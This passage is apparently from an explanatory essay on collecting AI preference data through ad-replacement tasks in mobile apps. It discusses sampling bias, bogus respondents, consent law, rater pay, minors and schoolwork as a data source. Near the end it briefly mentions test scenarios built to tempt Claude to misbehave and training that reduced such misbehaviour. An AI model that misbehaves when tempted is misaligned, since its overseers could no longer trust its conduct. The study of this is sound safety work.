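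The other rows come from more favorable tests. In 2014, Goel and colleagues used Pollfish to ask 1,065 people 12 questions about social and political attitudes, which took seven hours and cost $1,500. They compared the answers with Pew's telephone polls. Rothschild and Konitzer report state-by-state forecasts of the 2016 presidential election based on Pollfish data, after heavy statistical adjustment.

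| Test | Volunteer sample | What it was up against |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 28 official measures | 5.8 points off | Probability panels: 2.6 points off |
| Goel and colleagues, 12 attitude questions | 7.2 points from Pew's polls | General Social Survey: 8.6 points from Pew's polls |
| Rothschild and Konitzer, vote in 50 states | 4.24 points off | Average of many polls: 3.62 points off |

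The rows use different measures of error, so comparisons within a row are more useful than comparisons between rows. In the second row, Pollfish came closer to Pew's polls than the $5 million General Social Survey did. But Pew and the General Social Survey worded their questions differently, and Pew used telephones while the General Social Survey sent interviewers, so some of the 8.6 points reflects those differences rather than error. When answers can be checked against a known fact, volunteers have usually done worse. Goel and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons, in which volunteer samples had errors of 5 points against 3 and 7 points against 5.

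Pew's opt-in samples were close to the true figures on the 2020 vote, citizenship and how well people spoke English. They also beat the probability panels on turnout. Two of the three opt-in samples came within a point of the true figure, while all three probability panels were 8 or 9 points too high, because people who agree to join a panel are also more likely to vote. Inviting people at random doesn't do much to correct for a trait that makes them more likely to accept. On other subjects, the opt-in samples were far off. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* reports that they overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points on average and understated the share who had worked for pay in the past week by 12.

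Volunteer samples have their best record in election polling. *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data* describes a 2012 election poll of Xbox players, far too many of whom were young men. After adjustment, the results were in line with the best traditional polls and the final vote. In 2013, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research similarly concluded that volunteer samples had often done well in electoral polling, but that the evidence was "less clear in other domains" (quoted in MacInnis and colleagues, 2018, *The Accuracy of Measurements*).

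Elections are unusual because pollsters can adjust for how people voted last time and learn a few weeks later whether they were right. There is no official count of how many people would rather have three short steps for cleaning a jumper than a paragraph about tannins. A company could therefore train on a badly skewed pool for years without anything like the November 1936 election to reveal the error.

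### Submariners and space travellers

Some of the error in opt-in polls comes from respondents who don't answer sincerely. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts how a December 2023 poll by The Economist and YouGov made international news by finding that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question, word for word, and got 3%.

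Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* attributes the problem to "bogus respondents", who click through surveys as fast as they can to collect rewards. In a 2022 opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 and 24% of those who said they were Hispanic claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Fakers probably inflated these figures by claiming to belong to groups that researchers are looking for, or by saying yes to every question, including the one about ethnicity. Young and Hispanic people themselves are unlikely to be worse at surveys.

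Screening helps less than one might hope. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents surveyed just after the 2024 election. One was a set of trap questions. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social network that Pew had made up. In all, 18% failed at least one trap question. Before any screening, an answer was about 7 points more popular on average when listed first. Removing the people who had failed a trap question cut this difference to 3 points.

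Another method, matching people to voter records, made the data worse because it excluded everyone who declined to give a name and address, and those people were the more honest half of the sample.

Mercer's survey also came close on the election. Without screening, it had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% each, which was right for Harris and 2 points low for Trump. After screening, Harris led by 3 to 7 points, depending on the method. The genuine volunteers leaned toward Harris, while the fakers claimed to have voted for Trump. These two errors happened to cancel, so the unscreened result alone made the sample look good. In an earlier study of the 2020 election, respondents like these fakers had overwhelmingly claimed to have voted for Joe Biden, so Mercer suspects that many of them simply name the winner.

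Check questions in feedback tasks are a form of trap, and Mercer's results suggest that traps remove much but not all of the problem. When a customer asks for young raters, the platform may have to rely on self-reported ages, as Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen did. Their location data came from the distribution system, so it is harder to fake. Rapidata's raters also have less to gain by faking than people who live off survey rewards, although this reasoning does not cover bots or organised fraud.

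### Why more answers don't help

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how sample size and selection combine. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that for any sample at all, however people came to be in it,

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here the error is the sample's average answer minus the whole population's. The share of the population that answered is f. The standard deviation of answers across the population, σ, measures how much people's answers differ. The correlation across the population between answering and the answer itself is ρ (rho). It is zero if people who prefer answer A and people who prefer B are equally likely to take part, and positive if those who prefer A are more likely to.

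In the proof, R is 1 for everyone who answered and 0 for everyone else. The error equals the covariance between R and people's answers, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, so this one is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing by f gives the formula. This is all algebra, so it holds however people were chosen. It does assume that they answered truthfully, so any bogus answers add to the error.

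This example uses Rapidata's largest claim about its reach, 32 million people. The other inputs are illustrative: a round figure of 5 billion for the world's adults, a question on which they split evenly between two answers (so σ = 0.5), and a ρ of 0.005, a correlation most researchers would consider negligible.

f = 32 million / 5 billion = 0.0064

error = 0.005 × √(0.9936/0.0064) × 0.5 ≈ 0.005 × 12.46 × 0.5 ≈ 0.031

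The sample would be wrong by about 3.1 percentage points. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, so matching that error would take (0.5/0.0311)², or about 258, randomly chosen people. A naive margin of error for 32 million answers would be less than 0.02 percentage points. Meng warns that more data can make us more confident in a wrong answer.

The value of 0.005 is about the size of the correlation Meng estimated for the 2016 election, which was negative. In a large academic survey that year, Trump voters were slightly less likely than others to report their choice. Meng calculated that with a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible American voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The imaginary world sample has 14 times as many people but is less accurate, because the population is more than 20 times as large. Nobody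 has measured ρ for preferences between chatbot answers. It would also vary by question, since a pool that is too young still gives the right result where young and old people agree.

A larger pool reduces the error only if it brings in the people who were missing. In the example, the pool contains 68 of every 10,000 adults who prefer answer A and 60 of every 10,000 who prefer B. If the company doubles its reach through the same kinds of apps, the figures become 136 and 120. A still gets 53.1% of the sample's vote and the error is still 3.1 points, because f has doubled but ρ has risen too.

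An error of 3.1 points would be enough to swap DALL-E 3 and Midjourney in Rapidata's ranking of image generators. Training can also magnify the error. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, A and B, but the reward model estimates that 53.1% prefer A. In the ideal training run that Lambert describes, with β = 0.1, a chatbot that began by giving each answer half the time would end up giving A about 78% of the time.

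The best-known demonstration with real data is *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), which compared two very large surveys with official counts of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. In spring 2021, the survey from Facebook and the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University got about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse got about 75,000 per wave. By May the Facebook survey was 17 percentage points too high and the Census survey was 14 points too high. An Axios–Ipsos poll with only about 1,000 responses, drawn from a panel that gives internet access to households without it, was much closer to the official counts.

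Bradley and colleagues calculated that the 250,000 Facebook responses gave an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 10 would. A rough check, (0.5/0.17)², gives about 9.

Both big surveys invited people at random, one from Facebook users and the other from American addresses, and both weighted the replies. Neither was a pure volunteer sample, but very few people replied. So the case is a warning about any pool in which most people say no, more than about apps in particular, and it fits Lusinchi's account of 1936 rather well.

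### Who ends up in an ad-replacement pool

A person's preferences can influence a model only if they own a smartphone, use one of the apps that carry the tasks, and have not paid to remove advertisements. They must also accept a task when it appears and pass the check questions often enough to stay in.

Small differences at each stage multiply. If one group is 10% more likely than another to get through each of the five stages, it is 1.1⁵, or 1.61, times as likely to get through all five. Two groups of equal size would then make up 62% and 38% of the pool. These numbers are invented, and in practice some of the stages probably pull in opposite directions. For example, richer people are more likely to own a smartphone but also more likely to pay for an app without advertisements.

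Acceptance may be the least worrying stage. If Corkill is right that 50% to 60% of users choose the task, the rate is far higher than the 9% who answered telephone polls in 2012. The choice of apps is harder to judge. Rapidata lists more than 3,000 apps, which should reduce the influence of any one game's players, but heavy players see more advertising breaks and so get more chances to answer. The check questions may also skew the sample by removing people who read slowly or are puzzled by a translated caption.

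Advertising prices could skew the sample further. App owners would normally sell each advertising break to the highest bidder, so a feedback company that offers the same amount everywhere will win the breaks that advertisers pay least for. Rapidata's starting price is $4 per 1,000 answers, with at most three answers in a session, so it earns no more than $12 from 1,000 sessions and has to pay app owners out of that. If advertisers paid $20 for 1,000 breaks in one country and $3 in another, the tasks would go to the second. In Zhou's strategy game, the developer gave up only about $2.50 for every 1,000 advertisements replaced, if each set of five comparisons replaced one advertisement.

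So the raters might be disproportionately people whose attention is cheap to buy, which would often mean poorer people and poorer countries. This is an inference from how advertising works, not a measured effect, and the published evidence fits it only partly. Rapidata says the choice of audience influences its prices, as one would expect if some people's attention costs more. The surplus of Africans and shortage of North Americans in Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen's study also fit, but its slight surplus of Europeans and shortage of Asians do not. The apps that Rapidata happened to work with at the time may explain the pattern just as well.

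Over-representing poorer countries might be welcome, given how little say their people have had over most technology. But a customer who believed that the pool represented the world's population would not know to allow for it.

### Contractors are volunteers too

Defenders of consumer channels have a good answer to much of this, which is that AI companies would realistically otherwise use contractors and crowdworkers, not a probability sample of the world's population. Those workers are volunteers too, since they looked for the work, signed up and passed a screening test. Rapidata makes a version of this argument when it contrasts its global distribution with "siloed workforces".

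The older pools were narrow even by the standards of volunteer samples. Goel and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 American workers on Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic found its first raters. The workers were younger than the US population and more often male, white, highly educated and liberal. InstructGPT had about 40 raters. Even if OpenAI had drawn them at random from all the adults on Earth, the typical error on an evenly split question would have been 0.5/√40, or 7.9 points, compared with 3.1 points for the imaginary pool of 32 million.

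The big pool loses its advantage over 40 random people once ρ reaches about 0.013, which happens when people who prefer answer A are about 38% more likely to be in the pool than people who prefer B. A gap of that size would be surprising for a question about ducks, but less so for one about religion or how a chatbot should talk to someone's children, if the pool consists largely of young people who play games on their phones. The vaccine surveys were designed far more carefully and were still off by twice as much.

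But the real 40 were not a random sample either, so they had a bias on top of the 7.9 points. An app that reaches 145 countries is very likely an improvement on them for most questions. The survey record does count against the further claim that such a pool is "truly representative", because that claim rests on the number of people and countries, and a large sample did not make the Digest's poll representative.

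## The consent objection: advertisement swaps, low pay and schoolwork

People who sign up to rate chatbot answers for a data company know they are taking on work and roughly what it pays. Someone who taps a picture to get back to a game may not think of it as work, and may be twelve years old. For critics who care about consent, this is a problem even if the data are good and the raters match the world's population in every respect, because the raters may never have known what they were contributing to.

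### What valid consent requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and as easy to withdraw as to give. For a rater, this means knowing who wants the answers and why, and being able to refuse without losing much and to change their mind later.

Research ethics has similar standards. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) advises researchers to get consent before collecting data, explain how they will use it and pay people fairly. It recommends following ethics boards' practices even when no board has authority over the project. Ethics boards usually have no authority over commercial labelling, because the American federal rules on human subjects mainly cover research that the government funds or regulates.

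Some projects meet these standards easily. The three annotators for *MedFabric* (2026), a test of how well software detects fabricated medical statements, each first joined a call about the task, its purpose and the planned use of their work. They consented during the call and earned $50 an hour. The four temporary workers who annotated online posts for *Directed Social Regard* (2026) signed consent forms before they began, partly because the texts could be upsetting.

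Nobody can hold a call with each of 5,000 people who will give three answers apiece, so a reasonable consent standard for phone tasks has to be less demanding. A sentence on the screen saying who is buying the answers and what for would tell people most of what they need to know. Zhou came close to this by telling the strategy game's players about the study and asking them to agree before they started.

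### What a player can find out

Corkill told VentureBeat that Rapidata offers users a choice between having companies "buy your eyeballs" and annotating some data and giving feedback. If apps describe the choice in words like these, players know what sort of activity they are choosing, but they still don't know who wants the answers or why.

Raters are unlikely to learn from the task itself who the customer is or what their answers are for. The customer writes an instruction, such as "Which image matches the description better?", and can add a short piece of context. Raters see both but not the job's name, and Rapidata's list of job settings has no field for the customer's identity or purpose.

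Players can read about the tasks in Rapidata's *Privacy Policy* (2022), which describes them as helping to process data unrelated to users, such as by finding an object in a picture. The policy doesn't mention training AI models or name the "clients" who receive the answers. Rapidata often can't name them, and its homepage introduces its customers under the heading "Trusted, but often not allowed to disclose". On the same page, Rapidata promises customers that it will not sell their data or train AI models on it. It makes no such promise to raters, because selling their answers for AI training is a large part of its business.

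The policy also seems to be out of date. Rapidata writes there that the information it gives clients does not intentionally contain personal details such as gender. But the sample output in Rapidata's *Interpreting the Results*, a guide to what customers receive, lists individual raters with their country, language and trust score, and for most of them an age group, gender and occupation. These details don't include names, but a player who read the policy would get the wrong idea of what customers see.

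Rapidata may not be relying on consent as its legal basis for processing raters' data. It says the main purpose of this processing is to fulfil its contracts with clients and partners. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data to perform a contract, but only a contract with the person the data are about. Rapidata could instead rely on "legitimate interests", a separate legal ground that requires it to weigh its interests against those of the people affected. It would then not need raters' consent, though they would have a right to object. This might satisfy a regulator but not critics who complain that the players don't know what they are part of.

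A player can easily stop by declining the next task, but taking back old answers is much harder. Rapidata recognises a right to erasure but asks people to prove their identity, for instance with a copy of an identity document. It identifies raters by an anonymous ID, so the document would not show which answers are theirs. A player would have to give the company more personal information than it had before, and would probably still not get the answers erased. If a reward model has already been trained on the answers, deleting the records doesn't undo their effect.

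Players do get some protection. Rapidata's *Terms of Service* (2022) calls them "Ad-Users" and forbids customers to supply anything that could harm them. Violent or sexual material needs a permit, and Rapidata inspects random samples of what customers upload. But those terms are an agreement with customers and partners, and they contain little about what Rapidata owes its raters.

Users of comparison sites know more about what they are taking part in. People go to Arena to compare models and can see that they are voting, even if some don't realise that Arena sells detailed analyses of the results. They can also leave at any time without losing their place in a game.

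### "Watch an advertisement or do a task"

Whether the swap is a free choice depends on what happens to people who say no. European regulators have considered a similar question about "consent or pay", where a website lets users either accept tracking for personalised advertising or pay a fee. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded in its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) that in most cases large online platforms cannot obtain valid consent if these are the only two options. It said they should consider adding a free version with advertising that uses less personal data, or none.

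The board worries mainly about detriment, because a person who will neither accept tracking nor pay loses the service. That loss matters a great deal if friends or employers expect them to use it. The board also considers how much power the company has over its users, and whether it bundles several purposes into one request.

By these standards, the swap looks fairly mild. A player who refuses the task watches an advertisement and then carries on with the game. Candy Crush is also easier to live without than a dominant social network. The opinion doesn't directly apply, because it covers only large platforms and behavioural advertising.

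A feedback task could serve as the free alternative that the board recommends. Someone who dislikes tracking could support an app with a few taps, much as Sudar and colleagues hoped when they proposed labelling tasks as a substitute for advertisements that require a lot of data. This would work only if the task collected less personal data than the advertisement. Rapidata may receive a user ID, IP address, device information and location from its advertising partners, and it profiles raters to choose their tasks. That is much more than the raters' answers, though probably less than many advertisers collect.

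The app's developer also controls how unpleasant the alternative is. Replacing a 15-second advertisement with a 60-second one would lead more people to choose the task, even though the task would be no more attractive and they would know nothing more about it. So the high acceptance rate that Corkill reports is weak evidence that people want to help train AI.

A company also could not tell from the answers whether people had felt free to refuse. In Sudar and colleagues' experiment, players who had to label images were about as accurate as those who could choose, and liked the tasks just as much. Real players might resent compulsion more than these paid participants did. But on this evidence, a company could remove the choice without losing accuracy, and its quality checks would not detect the change.

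European law on repeated consent requests may soon change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed on a proposal to make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again for consent to cookies (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The European Parliament had not settled its own position. The rule is about tracking, so an app could presumably keep offering a task at every break.

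Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a ChatGPT user who gave an answer a thumbs up also handed over the question that led to it, even if it was a medical question they would rather have kept private. Anthropic asked users for permission with the switch already set to "on". The GDPR doesn't treat a pre-ticked box as consent, so a company that used such a switch in Europe would need another legal ground.

Meta also uses consent-or-pay to get AI training data directly, with a coding agent that costs much less if customers let the company train on their work, according to Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training*. Verb, a data marketplace, gives people more control than any of the channels above. Its users choose which kinds of phone activity to share, set a price and can refuse particular buyers. People who tap on pictures have less say over who gets their preferences, which is odd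 because a preference between two pictures is far less intimate than the data Verb collects.

### What an hour of taps is worth

Rapidata's published figures allow an estimate of what an hour of its unpaid raters' time costs a customer. At 12.5 seconds each, 288 sessions fit into an hour, with at most three answers per session at a starting price of $0.004 per answer:

288 × 3 × $0.004 ≈ $3.46

Rapidata charges more for complicated tasks. Its basic price has to cover its own costs and the advertising slots, and it doesn't publish the split. Even if raters received the whole basic price, they would earn less than half the American federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

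| Work | What the rater gets for an hour |
|---|---|
| Ad-replacement tasks on Rapidata | No money, but fewer advertisements |
| Comparing chatbot answers on Yupp, before it closed | Usually $1 to $5 |
| Annotating online posts for *Directed Social Regard* | $15 |
| Answering image questions on Prolific, in Teikari's test | About £25.67 |
| Annotating medical abstracts for *MedFabric* | $50 |

Defenders of the swap can reply that an hourly wage is the wrong comparison, because nobody does this for an hour. Suppose a player does a 12.5-second session instead of watching a 30-second advertisement. The player saves 17.5 seconds, which is worth nearly 4 cents if they value their free time at $8 an hour. The customer pays at most 1.2 cents for the session, so on these assumptions the player gains more than the customer spends.

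This seems right for a single session, if one accepts the advertisement as the starting point. It is less convincing for people who do many tasks. For the busiest player in Zhou's strategy game, labelling 2,000 images at four seconds each, roughly the pace in Sudar and colleagues' experiment, would take more than two hours in exchange for in-game currency. A platform could address this by capping unpaid tasks or paying people who do more than a set number.

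Under the ethics code of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, workers who collect or curate data should earn at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country, according to the checklist in *A³Bench* (2026). Whether someone playing Candy Crush counts as a worker is disputed. The question matters in practice to academics because Rapidata's homepage links to 24 papers that build on its services.

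Contractors' higher pay doesn't guarantee decent treatment. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, has described how the data company Appen dismissed a group of raters and then reinstated them. She saw the dismissals as part of a pattern of swift retaliation against technology workers who organise for better pay or raise ethical concerns. Players aren't employees, so they can't be dismissed, but they also have no colleagues to organise with and no employer to complain to.

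In *Better pay, clearer guidance*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025) point out that developers have an economic reason to invest in raters' working conditions, because better annotation can produce better AI systems. That reason is weaker for ad-replacement tasks. An extra answer costs less than half a cent, so a company can make up for careless answers by asking more people, as Teikari recommends, instead of improving raters' conditions.

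### Rewards that never arrived

When the reward is a skipped advertisement, the rater gets it at once. Promises of coins or credits are riskier, because several companies stand between the customer who wants the action and the player who expects the reward.

Tapjoy ran "offerwalls", lists inside mobile games of tasks that earned players in-game currency, such as signing up for a free trial, taking a survey or buying a product. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Tapjoy. According to the FTC's complaint, many players completed the tasks, sometimes spending money or giving out personal information, and never received the reward. The FTC alleged that Tapjoy received hundreds of thousands of complaints and did little about the advertisers responsible. The settlement required Tapjoy to monitor whether advertisers delivered the promised rewards and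 to investigate complaints. It included no fine, though breaking its terms could lead to one.

The same gap in responsibility could occur in feedback tasks. Prodege places rewarded surveys in apps, and its terms for app owners make the apps responsible for paying users. This works if the app is honest and solvent. If it isn't, a player is unlikely to sue over 50 coins, and an AI company could receive good preference data without learning that the raters had not been paid.

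### Children among the raters

Rapidata's *Age group* documentation lists "under 18" as an audience that customers can select. Two of the three raters in the company's 2025 sample output are in the "0-17" group, and one of them gives "Healthcare" as an occupation. A July 2026 sample includes a 0-17 rater in Spain. Rapidata may have made these examples up or chosen them carelessly, but they show that its system can return minors' answers to customers. Rapidata's *Filters* includes an example order that excludes under-18s, so customers apparently decide whether to include minors. The company's privacy policy does not mention children.

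Other companies set a minimum age. Toloka, which pays people for small tasks on their phones, says its app is for over-18s. Tapjoy now tells users that it doesn't knowingly provide its services to anyone under 16, or under the local age of online consent. Children may still use these services, but each company has a rule it can enforce.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires a parent's verifiable consent before a service collects personal information from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at these children and services that know a user is under 13. Personal information includes an ID that can be used to recognise a user over time and across different services, with an exception for some internal uses, so the law can apply to a company that never asks for names.

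The FTC tightened the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC wrote in its explanation of the amended rule that disclosing information to train or develop AI is not integral. A parent who agrees to let a child play a game has therefore not agreed to that disclosure. A platform might still avoid the requirement if it passed on only children's choices, with nothing that could identify a child.

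Under the GDPR, where an online service relies on consent, people can give it themselves from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 in countries that have lowered the limit. Younger children need a parent's authorisation. An age group that runs from 0 to 17 is therefore too broad to show who can consent, since it combines nine-year-olds, who need a parent's permission, with 17-year-olds, who don't.

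Asking every player for a passport would create a new privacy problem. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB tells online platforms to avoid age checks that unambiguously identify users, and warns them against permanently storing users' ages solely to meet their duty to protect minors under the Digital Services Act. The simplest remedy would be for a feedback platform to exclude everyone who reports being under 18 and to stay out of apps made for children. Some children would lie about their age, but the company would no longer offer minors to customers as a category.

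A company that wants answers from families can explain clearly how those answers will be handled, even inside a commercial app. The University of Oxford's *Who will have access to my survey answers?* covers a survey in Applaydu, an app from the chocolate brand Kinder. It explains that Kinder first collects the answers, that only Oxford researchers can see them after the transfer, and that the university will keep them for three years after publishing its findings. An Oxford ethics committee reviewed the study.

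### Preference data from homework

There is no documented case of a company selling preference data gathered through assigned homework, but it is easy to imagine one. A science program could show a pupil two AI-written explanations of photosynthesis and ask which is clearer. The pupil would get some practice in reading critically, and the company would get a comparison to sell. The company might pass some of the money on to schools as a cheaper licence, much as Meta charges less to customers who let it train on their code. In that case, the pupils' work would cover part of the school's software bill.

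Buyers would have a good statistical reason to want preference data from schoolwork. Ad-replacement tasks reach people who play games and choose to answer, but in schools that used the software, nearly every pupil would respond, including those who would never volunteer. Because 14-year-olds can't easily refuse homework, it could come closer to a complete sample of them than any phone app.

Some classroom software already collects ratings of AI output for its own use. Snorkl, which gives pupils automatic feedback on their work, has a "Rate this Feedback" button under each response. Users can say whether the feedback was accurate and helpful, and add a comment. The company's staff review every rating to improve the product. The instructions seem to be for teachers, who can check an assignment's settings first. Nothing suggests that Snorkl sells the ratings, but they are the same kind of judgment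 that AI labs buy.

Education Perfect, another company whose software gives pupils AI feedback, said during a 2024 trial that it did not use student answers to train its AI models. It also invited pupils to report incorrect feedback "so we can keep improving". The two statements are compatible, but a promise about pupils' answers doesn't necessarily cover their judgments of the AI's answers. A school that wanted to rule out the sale of preference data would need a contract that prohibits it.

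Companies have used classrooms to collect data for sale before. The National Research Center for College and University Admissions sent surveys to American high schools, where teachers and counsellors had pupils fill them in. The pupils believed the information would go to colleges, but according to the FTC, it also went to a company that sold it to commercial marketers. In a settlement that became final in 2003, the center agreed not to misrepresent how it would use such information. The pupils had good reason to trust a form their teacher handed out, and the same trust would make homework an effective way to collect preference data.

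American law would limit this kind of business without clearly forbidding it:

- The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires a parent's written consent before a school that receives federal money discloses identifiable information from a pupil's records. A school may share records with a software company that works under its direct control, but the company can use them only for the purpose the school authorised. Once a school or its contractor has removed everything that could identify a pupil, however, it can release the data without consent.
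- The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment makes school districts notify parents, and let them opt their children out, when anyone collects pupils' personal information in order to sell it or use it for marketing. An exception covers the development of educational products, which would probably protect a company that only improved its own teaching software. The law also gives parents rights over surveys on eight sensitive subjects, including politics, religion and family income. Asking pupils which of two chatbot answers about religion they prefer might come close to such a survey.
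- Under FTC guidance on COPPA, a school can consent for the parents of children under 13 if the company uses the information for the school's educational purposes and for no other commercial purpose. The FTC considered writing this into the 2025 rule but left it out. Selling preference data to an AI lab would clearly be another commercial purpose.

Much of this law stops applying once data no longer identifies a pupil, and a record that someone preferred explanation A to explanation B is easy to separate from the pupil who made it. The law protects pupils from having their information exposed, which is different from protecting them from doing unpaid work for an AI company.

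The GDPR also does not apply to truly anonymous data, but European regulators look more closely at whether pupils can refuse. The EDPB's general guidelines on consent give the example of a state school that wants to print pupils' photographs in a magazine. The pupils can validly consent if they lose nothing by refusing, but pupils who refused to do graded homework would lose marks.

### When a learning task might be fair

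Universities have long had a similar arrangement. Psychology students often take part in experiments for course credit, and many published findings depend on their participation. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires "equitable alternative activities" when a course demands participation or rewards it with extra credit. The alternative is usually something like a short written assignment. It needs to be equitable because students don't have much of a choice if the assignment takes five times as long as the experiment.

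Homework that produced preference data could meet the same standard. The teacher would offer an equally short alternative for the same marks, pupils would see in the software which company wanted the answers, and parents would hear about it in advance. Comparing two explanations and finding the flaw in one is a worthwhile exercise, arguably more so now that pupils read so much AI-written text. Under those conditions, it seems no one would be wronged.

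Duolingo, now one of the apps that carry Rapidata's tasks, began with a similar idea. Learners got free lessons and practised by translating real texts from the internet. Duolingo sold the translations, and CNN and BuzzFeed became customers in 2013. Luis von Ahn, one of Duolingo's founders, promoted the idea openly, and people who disliked it could learn a language elsewhere. The company later replaced the translation business with subscriptions and advertisements.

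Pupils may stop learning from such tasks before the buyer has enough data, though. They learn most from exercises when someone can tell them whether they were right, but an AI company has little need for new judgments on questions whose answers it already knows. The check questions in Zhou's game, which were more than a third of the total, could have taught players something. The game's useful data came from the remaining questions, on which no one could mark a player right or wrong. A school program would also need both kinds of question, and its owner would earn more by replacing check questions with unmarked ones. Class discussion could restore some of the educational value, since pupils can learn from defending a preference even when there is no correct answer, but it takes up a teacher's time and produces fewer comparisons.

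Offering pupils a real alternative exercise would also weaken the statistical case for using schools. If a third of the class chose it, perhaps because their parents distrusted AI companies, the pool would lose the pupils whose views the apps were already likely to miss.

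## The view that the choice of raters matters little

Who the raters are matters only if their judgments affect how a model behaves, and those judgments probably have less influence than they used to. Companies write down how their chatbots should behave and have AI models apply those documents in training. Much of the money spent on human judgment goes to specialists. Some of a model's leanings also come from the text it learned from before raters saw any of its answers.

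### Companies write the values down

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, and dozens of people there have contributed text. Staff from across its departments approve the final version. OpenAI also considers outside criticism.

The Spec has hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. It settles many questions that a company might otherwise put to raters. In one example, when a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should help, and it would violate the Spec by first asking the user to justify the business ethically. Many raters might prefer that the model ask. But when training teaches a model something contrary to the Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and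 changes either the behaviour or the Spec.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Raters are absent from the hierarchy described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), in which OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work.

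Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for its model Claude. When Anthropic published a new version in January 2026, it called the constitution the "final authority" on how Claude should behave and said that any other training should be consistent with it. The constitution is therefore supposed to take precedence over any rater preferences that conflict with it. *Claude's Constitution* credits many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models.

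A written rule also has an advantage over votes because people can argue with it. Someone who dislikes the tobacco example can quote it and explain why it is wrong, but nobody can point to the votes that made a chatbot blunt. OpenAI similarly argues against leaving these decisions to the models, since intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make.

### AI models apply the text

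Companies need a way to turn their published principles into training data. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, has the model use the principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training.

The same approach can produce preference data. A model writes several answers to a prompt and then ranks them by how well they fit a written principle. If the principle were "give the practical steps first", the model would pick the three short steps from the two answers about the wine-stained jumper. The result has the same form as a human rater's choice, so a reward model can learn from it in the same way. Anthropic lists such rankings among the training data that Claude now produces from the constitution.

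Other methods don't need comparisons. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic lists three steps it uses to align Claude: training on documents that fit the constitution, training on good responses to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in a range of environments. All three made Claude less likely to misbehave in test scenarios designed to tempt it. None of them requires public votes, though some of the environments might use a reward model trained on human choices.

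### Where the money goes

Yupp closed as labs were moving much of their spending from consumer feedback to specialists. Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI supply people such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, and Handshake, a careers site for students and graduates, has entered the same business. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. That October, investors valued Mercor at $10 billion, and the company said it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, enough to buy 375 million answers at Rapidata's starting price.

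Specialists often write rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain and assign points to each item. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and subtract three for guessing at a diagnosis. An AI judge can then use the rubric to mark thousands of answers. This gives the doctor's opinion a great deal of influence, and it would be odd to dilute it with the opinions of people without medical training.

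Other tasks, such as maths problems and coding, need no judge because a program can check the answer. Lambert noted that these tasks have become a larger part of training.

But these budgets are better evidence of where labs want their models to improve than of whose values the models have. A lab pays a tax lawyer to find a model's mistakes about tax. It probably doesn't care how the lawyer thinks a chatbot should talk to someone whose father has just died, but it still has to get that judgment from somewhere.

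### Leanings that come before any rating

The language model inside a reward model learns from an enormous amount of text before it is trained on any preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the leanings of that base model survive training on people's preferences. They took ten leading reward models that anyone can download, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. They gave each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a possible answer. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

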